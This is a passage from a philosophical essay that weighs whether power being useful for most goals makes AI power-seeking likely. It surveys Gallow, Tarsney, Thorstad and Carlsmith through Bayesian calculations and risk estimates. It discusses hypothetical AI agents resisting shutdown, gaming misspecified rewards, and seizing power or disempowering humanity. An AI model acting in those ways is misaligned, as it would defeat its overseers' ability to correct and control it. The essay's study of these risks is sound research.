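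So the claim that W is strong evidence of power-seeking is incomplete until someone says who it is meant for. If an author puts the argument to a hundred readers, ten like Sam and ninety like Ruth, their average credence in H rises by 2.1 percentage points, and more than half of that rise comes from the ten like Sam. There may be many readers like Sam among the general public, but there will be few among philosophers of AI.

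The example also conveniently assumes that Sam doubts W but agrees with Ruth about what would follow if W were true. A real person who doubts that power is useful to machines may also doubt that machines pursue useful things with much determination. If that person's credence in H given W were only 0.05, convincing them of W could not raise their credence in H above 0.05.

### Seeing a connection

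Neither of these answers explains why Einstein became more confident in his theory. He had known about the shift in Mercury's orbit all along, and he didn't imagine that knowledge away. Garber's explanation is that Einstein learned that his theory *implied* the shift.

Standard Bayesian theory cannot account for this kind of learning, because a person with perfectly coherent credences must already be certain of every logical truth. Garber thinks this standard is unreasonable. In his view, not knowing the smallest prime number above a million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

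Garber proposes to apply probability theory only to the sentences relevant to the problem at hand, one of which might be "T implies E". Within that problem we ignore the sentence's internal structure, so it can have any probability between 0 and 1 before we work out whether it is true. To keep it behaving like an implication, Garber adds a rule under which anyone certain of both T and "T implies E" must also be certain of E. He proves that a person can obey this rule and still be uncertain about practically every implication. When they discover that T does imply E, they update on this as they would on any other evidence, and their credence in T can go up.

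Garber also describes a case in which confidence would not go up. A scientist who designed a theory to account for some fact, and knew from the start that it would, should not become more confident in the theory on noticing that it does. Anyone who first arrived at H by reasoning from W is in the same position, because they have already used the connection between W and H.

To apply Garber's idea to W, we have to change it slightly. General relativity implies and explains the shift in Mercury's orbit, but H doesn't explain W, because power would be useful for most goals whether or not any AI system ever sought it. If there is an explanation, it goes in the opposite direction, and the usefulness of power would help explain why AI agents seek it. W doesn't strictly imply H either, but could at most make H more likely.

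Later versions of Garber's approach are more flexible. Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, relax some of his assumptions, so that their account also covers cases in which the theory makes the evidence likely without implying it. David Kinney (2019), in *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, accepts Garber's original solution for the sake of argument but finds the more flexible ones either unsound or insufficiently motivated. Colin Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style? Better Not*, rejects the whole approach and thinks that classical Bayesian theory can solve the problem without it. Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, say that philosophers do not regard any of the proposed solutions as definitive, and suggest that known evidence confirms a theory when we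 become more confident that nothing else could account for it. This would not help a defender of W, since nobody needs H to explain why power is useful.

We can set these technical disputes aside, because it is plain enough that people do change their minds when they notice connections. Tom is 95% sure that power would help with most goals. He has never connected this with AI, so his credence in H is 0.05 whether he supposes W to be true or false. Then he reads Omohundro's argument about the chess robot that resists being unplugged, and something falls into place. If power is useful for most goals, he now thinks, then AI agents might well go after it, and if it isn't, they would have little reason to. His credence in H given W goes up to 0.21, and his credence in H given not-W goes down to 0.01. Overall, his credence in H rises from 0.05 to

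0.95 × 0.21 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.20

That is a Bayes factor of 4.75, or nearly seven decibans. Tom would notice a change of that size, but it doesn't violate the limits that apply to learning W, because Tom did not learn W. Reading the argument changed his P(H|W) and left his credence in W at 0.95.

Suppose we follow Garber and treat the connection as a proposition, C, that Tom learned. By Bayes' theorem, Tom's credence in H after learning C can't be more than P(H)/P(C). His credence in H rose from 0.05 to 0.20, so his earlier credence in C can't have been higher than 0.25. If he had already thought C 95% likely, learning it could not have raised his credence in H above about 0.053. The example therefore fits the rule that only a doubtful premise can move a credence very far, with C as the doubtful premise.

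A defender of W can fairly point out that Tom's change of mind was reasonable and that W was essential to it. If Tom had thought W false, seeing the connection would have *lowered* his credence in H from 0.05 to 0.01. The defender can add that the argument affects many people in the same way. They already knew vaguely that money and power are useful, but had never considered what that might mean for a machine with a goal.

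A sceptic can reply that Tom has accepted a bridging premise without noticing. This seems right to me as far as the probabilities go, but how much it matters depends on what C says. If C were a truth of logic, anyone who shared Tom's other beliefs and thought clearly would have to agree with him, and the sceptic would have nothing left to dispute. If C says only that an agent has *some* reason to get whatever would help it achieve its goal, it is close to a truth of logic, but it doesn't justify a credence of 0.21, because the agent may have a much better reason not to. To get to 0.21, Tom must also have assumed something about how often AI agents will have goals that favour power, and how often the benefits will exceed the costs. Someone could follow every step of Omohundro's reasoning, reject those assumptions, and coherently leave their credence in H at 0.05.

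This also explains how sceptical arguments can greatly lower someone's credence in H without lowering their credence in W. Suppose Ruth reads Gallow, decides that pursuing power is riskier for an AI agent than she had assumed, and reduces her credence in H given W from 0.21 to 0.10. Her overall credence in H then falls from 0.20 to just under 0.10, though she is still 95% sure of W.

### Can a provable truth be news?

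Gallow dismisses the definitional version of W as uninteresting because it is so easy to establish. Tarsney quotes this complaint and replies to it because his own first results, about agents that prefer a wider range of options, might seem open to the same charge. He grants that these results are "formally fairly elementary" but gives two reasons to be interested in them.

One reason is that they cover several more specific claims about what is useful, such as the claim that survival is useful. A destroyed agent can only do nothing. A surviving agent still has that option and usually has others, so, with a little idealisation, survival never leaves an agent with fewer options than destruction does.

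His other reason has more to do with the connection that Tom noticed. The results imply that an agent may be willing to give something up for a more powerful position, and on the stricter of Tarsney's two definitions of having more options, it almost certainly will be. Suppose an agent values outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1. It can stay where it is, which is worth 0.50, or gamble on reaching a more powerful position worth 0.60. If the gamble fails, it gets 0. The agent will gamble as long as the risk of failure is below about 17%. If the more powerful position is worth only 0.51, the agent will accept a risk of up to about 2%. We can prove that the agent would accept some risk, but not how large a risk, and we would need to know that to predict what it will do.

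Tarsney admits that real choices rarely fit his definitions, since almost every option closes off some possibilities that another would leave open. He compares his results with I. J. Good's theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. The agent can always ignore the information and do what it would have done anyway, so looking can't make its prospects worse. Information is almost never free, but Tarsney says the theorem is "still interesting and informative".

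He makes the comparison to defend idealised results, but Good's theorem also suggests a different reply to the charge of triviality. A perfect reasoner would always have been certain of the theorem and would learn nothing from its proof, but ordinary people can go for years without thinking of it. Someone who had assumed that a sensible person might be better off refusing free information would learn something from Good's argument, even though it is short and contains no new facts about the world.

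The same is true of elementary results about power. A reader who accepts that power is useful, but assumes an agent would take it only if the agent had nothing to lose, can learn from Tarsney's argument about risk. To convince someone like Gallow, though, you would have to show that the risks AI agents actually face are small enough for those agents to accept, and no proof about agents in general can show that.

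## Does the weak thesis make power-seeking the default expectation?

The best-known argument for answering yes comes from Bostrom. In 2014 he combined instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which says that an agent of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. If both are true, a superintelligent AI could easily have a final goal unrelated to human welfare, and it would still have reasons to take resources that people need and to remove anyone who might stop it. Bostrom concludes, in a line Gallow quotes, that "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe", meaning a disaster that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

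Bostrom's wording is more cautious than this suggests. As Gallow notes, he never sets out a careful argument for the conclusion. He says only that we can begin to see the outlines of an argument for *fearing* it, and he flags most of his claims as speculative. He also assumes that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and that nobody has made a special effort to give it better goals. Gallow contrasts him with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2023 that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI in anything like current circumstances, "the most likely result" is that everyone on Earth will die. It takes much less evidence to justify fearing an outcome than to justify predicting that it is the most likely one.

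### From a tendency to a risk

Defenders of W think we can predict something about an agent even if we know nothing about its goals. Arbital compares the real world to an extremely complicated game. Suppose a very capable player has to choose at the start whether to keep the option of gathering more resources later or give it up permanently. We couldn't predict its individual moves, but we could be fairly confident that it would keep the option.

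This is convincing, but it compares having some resources with having none, which is the comparison Sharadin finds harmless. An agent that buys electricity with its owner's permission is also gathering resources. Arbital has a further argument for expecting an agent to take things without permission. A superintelligence that wanted as many paperclips as possible, and that nobody opposed, could make perhaps 10^55 of them by spreading as far as it could and converting all the matter it reached. We should expect whatever it does to produce at least that many, and trading with people under existing property laws doesn't look like a way to do so.

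The argument works for the agent it describes, but it assumes that the agent's goal has no upper limit and that nobody opposes the agent. Neither assumption comes from W. If people could switch the agent off as soon as it stole something, it might make more paperclips by trading.

Tarsney reconstructs the whole argument more carefully, in three steps.

1. Power is useful for most possible final goals, so agents that are good at choosing means to their ends have a default tendency to seek it.
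2. It is hard to be very confident, before deploying a new AI agent for the first time, that training has removed this tendency. Making an agent intelligent doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular goals, such as human welfare or a dislike of power. Giving it the goals we want may also be difficult, and so may checking that we have succeeded.
3. An agent with superhuman abilities that wanted power would be extremely dangerous. It might succeed and leave humanity powerless, it might use its power to achieve a final goal that is terrible for us, or it might harm us on the way to getting power.

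W belongs to the first step. The second step's conclusion is only that we shouldn't be *extremely* confident that a new agent won't seek power. If "extremely confident" means 99.9% sure, this implies that we should give power-seeking a probability above 0.1%. A person could accept the argument and put the probability at 1%, 20% or 60%.

Tarsney isn't sure how much weight to give the argument, and he aims to defend only part of its first step. He thinks it is still unclear whether unwanted tendencies will be hard to remove. He cites Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini, who argue that agents built around language models are easier to align with human wishes than agents trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for good results. If they are right, developers could sometimes be very confident that a new agent is safe, even though W is true.

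### Three meanings of "default"

People use the word "default" in at least three ways, and something can be the default in one sense but not in another. Suppose the manufacturer set an office printer to print on both sides of the page, but most of the staff dislike this and change the setting before they print.

"It prints on both sides by default" could mean that most pages come out double-sided, which is false in this office. It could mean that you should expect double-sided pages if you know only the factory setting, which is reasonable until you find out about the staff. Or it could mean that the printer will use both sides unless something prevents it, such as someone changing the setting. This is true even if somebody changes it every time.

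If the claim that AI agents will seek power by default means that they are more likely than not to seek power against their overseers' wishes, it is a claim that P(H) is greater than 0.5. W alone can't establish this. We would also have to know roughly what goals AI agents will have, how much they would gain from power, what they would risk by seeking it, and how often developers will fail to prevent it. Tarsney says he has given no argument for treating the goals of actual AI agents as random or nearly random, so for all he has shown, their values might predictably make them uninterested in power.

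If the claim is about what to expect without further information, W supports it a little better. If all you know about an agent is that it is rational, has some goal, and can gain power with no downside, you should expect it to take the power, or at least not to refuse it. But defying an overseer usually has downsides for the agent, so you would still need a view about those downsides before predicting defiance.

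Nobody forecasting the behaviour of a real AI system is that ignorant anyway. Gallow points out, before setting the matter aside, that an agent trained for a particular task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing. Arbital gives an example of how such information can override a default. If a certain oak tree is very precious to you, you won't cut it down for wood, even though most of the goals you might have had instead would give you a reason to.

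W gives the most support to the claim that power-seeking is the default if a default is something that holds unless there is a reason against it. For most goals, the usefulness of power gives an agent some reason to want it, and if nothing counts against seeking power, a rational agent will act on that reason. Arbital's article uses "default" in roughly this way, and it states that claims about instrumental convergence "are not futurological predictions". The claims mean that developers who want an agent that doesn't gather resources will have to build it that way on purpose. Whether developers will want to do this, try to do it or succeed is a separate question, so a person can agree with everything in the article and still have a low credence in H.

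Arbital adds that if developers try to build such an agent and fail, the result will be a return to the default. W doesn't support this stronger claim. A failed attempt to make an AI agent harmless could produce a ruthless agent, but it could also produce one that is lazy, confused or too cautious to be useful. To say which of these is likely, we would have to know how training goes wrong.

### Acting on a credence that doesn't change

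Defenders of W can defend the credence people already have in H without having to raise it. A doctor might recommend yearly scans because a patient's mother and sister both had the same cancer, even though rereading the family history wouldn't change the doctor's estimate of the risk. Similarly, W could justify the level of Ruth's credence even though it can hardly raise it.

Suppose Ruth runs a company that is about to give an AI agent access to its computer systems. For £1 million she can buy precautions, such as strict limits on what the agent can do without approval. If the agent sought power without them, the company would lose £20 million, and the precautions would prevent the whole loss. They are worth buying if her credence in H is above 0.05, because the expected loss is then more than their £1 million cost. Her credence is 0.20, so the expected loss is £4 million and she should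 buy them.

If Ruth then learns that W is true, her credence rises to 0.21 and the expected loss to £4.2 million, so she should still do what she had planned. This would change her decision only if the precautions cost between £4 million and £4.2 million. But if she learns that W is false, her credence falls to 0.01 and the expected loss to £200,000, so she should not pay for the precautions. Her decision therefore depends on W, although confirming W would not change it.

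Ruth should pay up to £40,000 to learn whether W is true. The answer would help her only if W is false. There is a 5% chance of that, and she would then be £800,000 better off for knowing.

Tarsney makes a related point about catastrophic risks. He says precise probabilities are in a sense beside the point, because a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent will show power-seeking tendencies would be "more than enough to worry about". This is surely right, and much lower probabilities would also be enough if the possible loss were large enough. If Ruth's company stood to lose £2 billion instead of £20 million, the precautions would be worth buying at any credence above 0.0005.

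But W doesn't imply that the chance is 50%, or 20%. If Ruth thought AI agents would hardly ever find defying their overseers worth the risk, and lowered P(H|W) to 3%, then with £20 million at stake she shouldn't buy the precautions, even though she would be as sure of W as before. W can justify a particular credence in H only together with an estimate of P(H|W), and people disagree about that estimate.

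The disagreement may not matter for easy precautions against enormous losses, because nearly everyone's credence will be above the threshold. It matters a lot for measures that require a large sacrifice, such as giving up a useful technology for ten years. Tarsney says the most interesting thing to calculate would be how likely an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it much worse off. We can also infer least from W alone in those cases.

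### Does the forecast only sound bold?

A defender of W might say that people find power-seeking AI far-fetched only because they are used to human beings. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky (2008) calls a claim an "antiprediction" if it sounds startling but is close to what you would say if you spread your credence widely over the possibilities. In his example, a reporter asked a man about his chances in a new Australian lottery, and the man said, "Fifty-fifty, either I win or I don't." You can tell him that he won't win without any special knowledge of the draw, because his ticket is one of millions of possible combinations.

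Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to aliens. He thinks "They won't have a sense of humour" means only that alien minds will fall outside the tiny fraction of possible minds that have one, although it sounds like a detailed claim about alien psychology.

How good an antiprediction is depends on how you divide up the possibilities. *Antiprediction* (Nesov, Yudkowsky and colleagues) gives the example of someone who has no idea whether a process takes nanoseconds or centuries. If she spreads her credence evenly over a logarithmic scale, so that each tenfold increase in time gets the same share, she should think it very unlikely that the process takes between one and three years. On a scale from one nanosecond to one century, the probability is about 2.6%. But on the same scale, she should be 89% sure that the process takes less than a year. If she spread her credence evenly over the hundred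 years instead, that figure would be 1%.

Both scales seem to represent ignorance, yet they lead to opposite forecasts. The lottery doesn't have this problem, because we know the organisers designed the draw to give every combination the same chance.

H is about what AI agents will do, and most possible courses of action don't involve taking power from anyone. If we spread our credence over those courses of action, the antiprediction is that AI agents won't seek power. Anyone who gives H a credence of 0.5 because an agent will either seek power or not is making the same mistake as the man with the lottery ticket. A different claim, that AI agents will have final goals unlike ours, is a reasonable candidate for an antiprediction if we think of their goals as a random draw. Gallow quotes Yudkowsky's picture of a map of all possible minds, on which humans fill one tiny circle.

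A defender can reply that we should spread our credence over goals and then work out what an agent with each goal would do. This is sensible, and W is useful here because it implies that power would help with most of the goals. But we can't derive the probability of power-seeking from W alone. Suppose there are 100 equally likely goals and power would help with 95 of them, so W is true. If the benefits of seeking power against an overseer's wishes exceed the risks for 60 of the goals, a rational agent has a 60% chance of doing so. If they exceed the risks for only five, the chance is 5%.

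A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that aliens might have a sense of humour, because useful traits should turn up in many kinds of minds. Another replied that humour would benefit only a small share of possible minds, since a creature that lived alone, for example, would have no use for it. Both treated usefulness as a reason to depart from an even spread over possible minds. The argument from W to H treats the usefulness of power in the same way, so H is an ordinary prediction that needs evidence and can't be justified by ignorance alone.

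Yudkowsky also suggests testing how strong your predictions are by imagining that events contradict your analysis, and asking whether you would be as indignant as if Mars had started to orbit the Sun in squares. Someone who was certain of W might be surprised to see a thousand capable AI agents do nothing but their assigned work. But they would have no right to be indignant, because W is compatible with that outcome.

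### A warning about what could happen

Another commenter on the essay complained that Yudkowsky kept arguing that an AI *could* improve itself explosively, and implying that this showed it *would*. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) found a similar gap in Omohundro's work on AI drives, one of five predictions it examined.

Armstrong and colleagues divide Omohundro's thesis into two claims. The weaker claim is that an AI system of an ordinary design *could* end up with the drives he describes, which they judge to be "nearly certainly true". This claim is about possible behaviour, so it differs from W. In Omohundro's story about the chess computer, each change makes the machine better at chess, so nothing in its original programming would prevent the change. The stronger claim is that AI systems would be very *likely* to have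 these drives. Armstrong and colleagues think this claim needs several assumptions that Omohundro didn't defend.

Armstrong and colleagues identify one of these assumptions by looking at people. If an AI system could have any motivation that a human can have, then many humans are counterexamples to Omohundro's claim. Plenty of people reject high-powered careers, and some even avoid becoming better reasoners. The Puritan minister John Cotton warned that learning and wit make a person fitter to act for Satan. So Omohundro has to assume either that superintelligent AI systems will have different motivations from these people, or that these people would also develop the drives if they became superintelligent. Armstrong and colleagues find this plausible but say that Omohundro offered no real evidence for it.

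Another assumption is that an AI system would gain by becoming a strict maximiser of expected utility, an agent that scores every outcome and always picks the action with the highest average score. Omohundro argued that other agents can exploit anyone who doesn't choose this way. Armstrong and colleagues reply that people aren't strict maximisers, yet they don't usually lose money repeatedly to the same trick. An agent might also worry that becoming a maximiser would permanently destroy values it had failed to write down. The pressure to change would be strongest in a highly competitive environment, where others would exploit any weakness.

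They add that the drives would have to be strong enough for AI agents to sacrifice everything else to their goals. Wanting more resources is a problem only if the agent gets them in a dangerous way, such as by killing people. They call this "plausible but unproven", and think it is more likely if AI systems' goals are much simpler than human morality.

They conclude that Omohundro's paper works much better as a warning about what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. They also suggest that it could serve as a simplified model, like economists' supply and demand curves. Real markets depart from the curves, but an economist can use them to ask how a particular market departs and why. Designers could likewise explain why their own system would behave differently from Omohundro's simplified agent, and whether this makes it safer. Calling power-seeking the default in this sense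 seems reasonable. It gives us something to compare real systems with, but no estimate of how often they will match it.

### Who has to prove what?

Armstrong and colleagues also treat critics' repeated failure to dispose of the danger as evidence for it, though not as proof. People would propose easy solutions, often in question sessions at conferences, and the defenders would find a flaw every time. If experts keep offering bad counterarguments, the next one that seems quick and obvious is probably bad too.

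That is a good reason to distrust easy solutions but a weaker reason to expect power-seeking, because showing that a danger is hard to rule out doesn't show that it is likely. The critics' arguments have also improved since 2014. Gallow, Sharadin and Thorstad argue that the case for expecting power-seeking has gaps. They don't propose an easy way to make AI safe, so finding a flaw in such a proposal doesn't answer their argument.

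The main objection to the word "default" is that it can shift the burden of proof without any new evidence. Suppose a critic says that AI agents probably won't seek power. A defender answers that power-seeking is the default, so the critic has to show why a particular system would be an exception. The critic now loses unless they produce evidence, although the defender has offered only W. But the critic could just as well say that obedience is the default, because developers train for it, and demand proof of disobedience. Neither has given the other a reason to change their credence in H.

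Gallow similarly complains that people defend the phrase "will be incentivised" as meaning that power would be useful to an AI, but then rely on it as if it meant that the AI would pursue power.

The best reply is that a burden of proof can be a rule about how to act rather than what to believe. A medicines regulator makes manufacturers show that a new drug is safe before selling it. It does this because approving a dangerous drug can do far more harm than delaying a safe one, not because it thinks most new drugs are dangerous. Similarly, we could reasonably ask AI developers for evidence of safety without claiming that their systems will probably seek power.

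Arbital asks for something less demanding. Anyone who relies on a plan that is safe only if the best way to make as many paperclips as possible involves gathering no more resources should clearly flag that assumption. This is fair, but someone whose forecast is right only if AI agents will usually find power-seeking worth the risk should flag that assumption too.

A rule about action still has to specify how much evidence is enough, and this depends on the credence you start with. People who are all 95% sure of W could start with very different credences in H. Suppose Ruth will go without the precautions only if a safety test brings her credence in H below 0.05. If she starts from 0.20, she needs a result that is more than 4.75 times as probable if the agent won't seek power as if it will. With the same threshold, someone who starts from 0.60 needs a ratio above 28.5, and someone who starts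 from 0.03 doesn't need a test.

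## Do the other premises do all the predictive work?

People equally sure of W can still disagree widely about H, so their disagreement must come from other premises. Gallow goes further, writing that the claim about what AI agents will pursue is "the one doing the work" in any argument that doom is the default result, which suggests that W contributes nothing.

### From useful to pursued

If Gallow were a billionaire, he could probably achieve more of his ends. But he isn't likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it, and he might fail anyway. To forecast what someone will do, we need to know what they would have to give up to try, how likely they are to succeed, what happens if they fail, and what else they could do.

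Gallow thinks people overlook this because of a motte-and-bailey, in which a speaker makes a bold claim (the bailey), retreats to a modest claim that sounds like it (the motte) when challenged, and returns to the bold one afterwards. Here the motte is that power would be useful to an AI agent, and the bailey is that the agent will pursue it.

People have suggested to Gallow that a superintelligent agent would face much smaller drawbacks in getting power than we do. He answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is already assuming something about its desires. This is right about many drawbacks but not about the risk of failure. An agent that is better at planning will fail less often at most things it tries, whatever it wants. Greater ability therefore probably makes an agent more likely to pursue what is useful to it, but can't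 guarantee that it will, because the agent may still dislike what it would have to do.

Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. W is about goals taken one at a time. If an agent has several goals, taking power may help it achieve one and prevent it from achieving the others.

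In his Open Philanthropy report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gives an example that favours the other side. Most people don't devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He thinks almost everyone seeks power in some circumstances, especially when they can easily get it and keep it.

Money is useful in all of these examples, yet most people go after it only when it is lying across the street. The effort, the risk and the person's other values explain the difference, not the usefulness of money.

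### The argument from misalignment

One common way to bridge the gap is what Thorstad calls the argument from misalignment. Its first premise is that humanity will soon build and deploy a wide range of misaligned AI agents, meaning roughly agents with goals that people didn't intend or wouldn't want them to have. Its second premise is that misaligned agents would probably pursue certain things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Together these give the catastrophic version of the strong thesis (S). W supports the second premise because it implies that misaligned agents with very different goals would all have a use for power.

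Thorstad objects that "misaligned" can mean something very mild. An agent that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, and it wouldn't be surprising if many agents were like this. But such mild misalignment gives us no reason to expect them to disempower anyone. To do that, an agent would have to care far less than it should about disempowering people, or want something else so much that the amount it could realistically get would outweigh the harm.

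Defenders point to two ways training can produce bad goals. Developers may reward the wrong thing. For example, researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. An agent may also learn a goal that works well in training but badly elsewhere. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys also came to value the keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

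Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that no known example comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument requires. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so it can test treatments on them. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model he calls far from the best available. The model rejected it and gave the right moral reasons.

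This is a good answer to the worry that an AI system would misunderstand the instruction. It is weaker evidence about what the system would do, because a system can know what people want without wanting it too. Thorstad himself notes that an agent that wished to disempower humanity would have little to gain by telling us, which limits what we can learn by asking.

But Thorstad claims only that the argument's defenders haven't shown how bad the misalignment will be, so he doesn't need to show that AI agents will be safe. He comes to a similar conclusion about the mathematical theorems on power-seeking. He concludes, under the heading "Nothing from nothing", that the case for dangerous power-seeking needs more assumptions about AI agents than many authors have supposed. It needs assumptions about how developers build a system, how well the system learns values and what environments it trains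 in.

### What the forecast needs besides W

Some who take the danger seriously accept much of this. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, write that, according to the argument, advanced AI systems are likely to seek power dangerously "under certain assumptions". In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith admits that he left the idea of instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some earlier work, and sets out what has to be true of an AI agent before it will seek power in ways people didn't intend. Combining his conditions with those of Gallow and Thorstad gives six bridging premises.

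1. The system pursues goals in the relevant sense. It compares plans by their outcomes, acts on the plan it chooses and doesn't abandon it halfway. A language model might be able to write a plan without its own behaviour coming from one. The system also has to consider plans that involve taking power.
2. Its goals are large in scale, or at least extend far enough into the future. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to take over extra computers and use them.
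3. No other value restrains it, as fairness and the rule of law restrain Thorstad.
4. Seeking power is worth the cost and the risk.
5. It has the opportunity.
6. Its goals differ badly from ours. An agent with good goals would also find power useful, but its goals could rule out taking power in ways people object to.

Carlsmith thinks AI developers are on course to build agents that meet the conditions about planning and about caring what happens in the world, since a good artificial employee would have to meet them. He is much less sure that seeking power will be worth it for such agents.

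He explains why with the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to lie and steal to get it, and then live abroad under a false name. Suppose she rates her present life at 60 out of 100, life as a rich fugitive at 90 and failure at 10. She also takes 20 points off success because she hates lying and stealing. The attempt is then worth

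0.5 × (90 − 20) + 0.5 × 10 = 40

This is less than 60, so she stays honest. She would steal only if her chance of success were above 83%. If she had no objection to lying and stealing, 63% would be enough. If she still objected but hated her job and rated her present life at only 30, she would steal at any chance above 33%. The $10 million is equally useful to her in all of these cases.

W comes closest to predicting behaviour by itself when taking power is extremely easy. Carlsmith considers an AI agent so far ahead of everyone else that it could take over the world in many different ways, each almost certain to work. It could probably find a way that didn't involve anything it objected to. In the employee's terms, the agent would be comparing 90 with 60. Carlsmith says "only very weak forms" of instrumental convergence are needed here, because the agent only has to see some advantage in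 having taken over.

Even here the agent has to want what it would gain, and Thorstad notes that most people find the prospect of ruling the world rather unappealing. The forecast also depends on whether any AI agent will be in such a strong position. Carlsmith finds this disturbingly plausible if AI abilities increase very quickly, but not obvious. The first superintelligent agent would arrive in a world that already had many slightly weaker AI systems, and people could have used them to improve security and monitoring. If takeover isn't easy, he says, it is harder to argue from the usefulness of ruling the world to the prediction that an agent will try.

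### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's 2021 report gives the best-known version of the whole argument, with a probability for each premise given that the earlier ones are true. The argument is about systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people.

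| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Does W support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% | No |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them. | 80% | No |
| 3. It will be much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | Yes |
| 4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | Yes |
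| 5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | Not directly |
| 6. That will be an existential catastrophe. | 95% | No |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all the premises, such as those caused by less capable systems. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, but the report keeps the original figures for the six premises. As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He later shortened the report by more than half for the book *Essays on Longtermism*. Thorstad works from that version, but his wording of the premises drops the condition that the earlier ones are true, so Carlsmith's percentages don't apply to it.

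These figures are rough. When Carlsmith tried low and high estimates for every premise, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI researcher Rohin Shah used his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later thought should be about 4%.

W enters the argument at premises 3 and 4. Carlsmith considers power useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition", but he uses the term "instrumental convergence" for an empirical claim. He thinks we should expect, by default, that an advanced system planning strategically in pursuit of faulty objectives will seek power in unintended ways in at least some circumstances.

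He allows for exceptions. A system that runs an electricity grid might wrongly send power only to town A during certain storms without trying to gain control of anything else. Training might also teach a system not to consider plans that involve seizing power. But he thinks this would be "a delicate dance", because the system would have to keep ignoring something useful that it was able to notice.

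*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) separates the claim that some capable AI systems will develop goals that conflict with ours from the claim that such systems will seek power to achieve them. W supports only the second. Carlsmith's premise 3 combines the two, since it is about how hard it will be to build systems whose faulty objectives don't lead them to seek power.

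### Three ways to measure a premise's work

"Predictive work" could mean at least three things, and the answer depends on which is meant. A simple chain of premises with invented probabilities shows how these meanings differ. As in Carlsmith's argument, each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Improbability in bits | Plausible range | Forecast across that range | Forecast if the premise is false |
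|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W: power would help with most final goals | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.090 to 0.099 | 0 |
| AI agents will have large-scale goals | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.057 to 0.152 | 0 |
| Nothing else they value will restrain them | 0.4 | 1.32 | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.048 to 0.166 | 0 |
| Seeking power will be worth the cost and risk | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.019 to 0.171 | 0 |

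The probability that all four premises are true is

0.95 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.095

A premise can affect a prediction by being improbable, which makes the conclusion less probable. We can measure this improbability in bits. A premise with probability *p* has −log₂(*p*) bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives one bit and a probability of 1/4 gives two. Bits add when probabilities multiply, so we can calculate each premise's share of the total. The whole chain has 3.4 bits, and W supplies 0.07 of them, or about 2%.

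We could also judge a premise by how much the forecast changes when we revise that premise's probability. Raising the probability of W from 0.95 to 1 raises the forecast from 0.095 to 0.10. Raising the probability that power-seeking will be worth it from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the forecast from 0.095 to 0.171. The ranges in the table are only guesses, but reasonable people disagree much more about whether power-seeking will be worth it than about W. The critics are therefore right that W is the wrong premise to investigate next.

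Finally, we can measure a premise's contribution by how much of the forecast would remain if the premise were false. If power didn't help with most final goals, this chain of reasoning would give us no reason to expect power-seeking, and the product would be zero. By this measure the critics are wrong, because W is as necessary as any other premise.

We estimated the other three probabilities in the table on the assumption that W was true. If power helped with hardly any goals, we would have no reason to give a probability of 0.5 to the claim that the benefits of seeking it will outweigh the drawbacks and risks. Deleting the top row raises the product to 0.10, but this doesn't show that W is useless, because leaving W out is different from supposing that it is false.

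Defenders of W shouldn't give the zero much weight, though, because every premise in the chain has the same score, and so would the premise that computers will continue to exist. The zero is also slightly too low as a forecast of H, because an AI agent might seek power for some other reason. Carlsmith mentions that an agent could come to want power for its own sake if power correlated with good performance in training.

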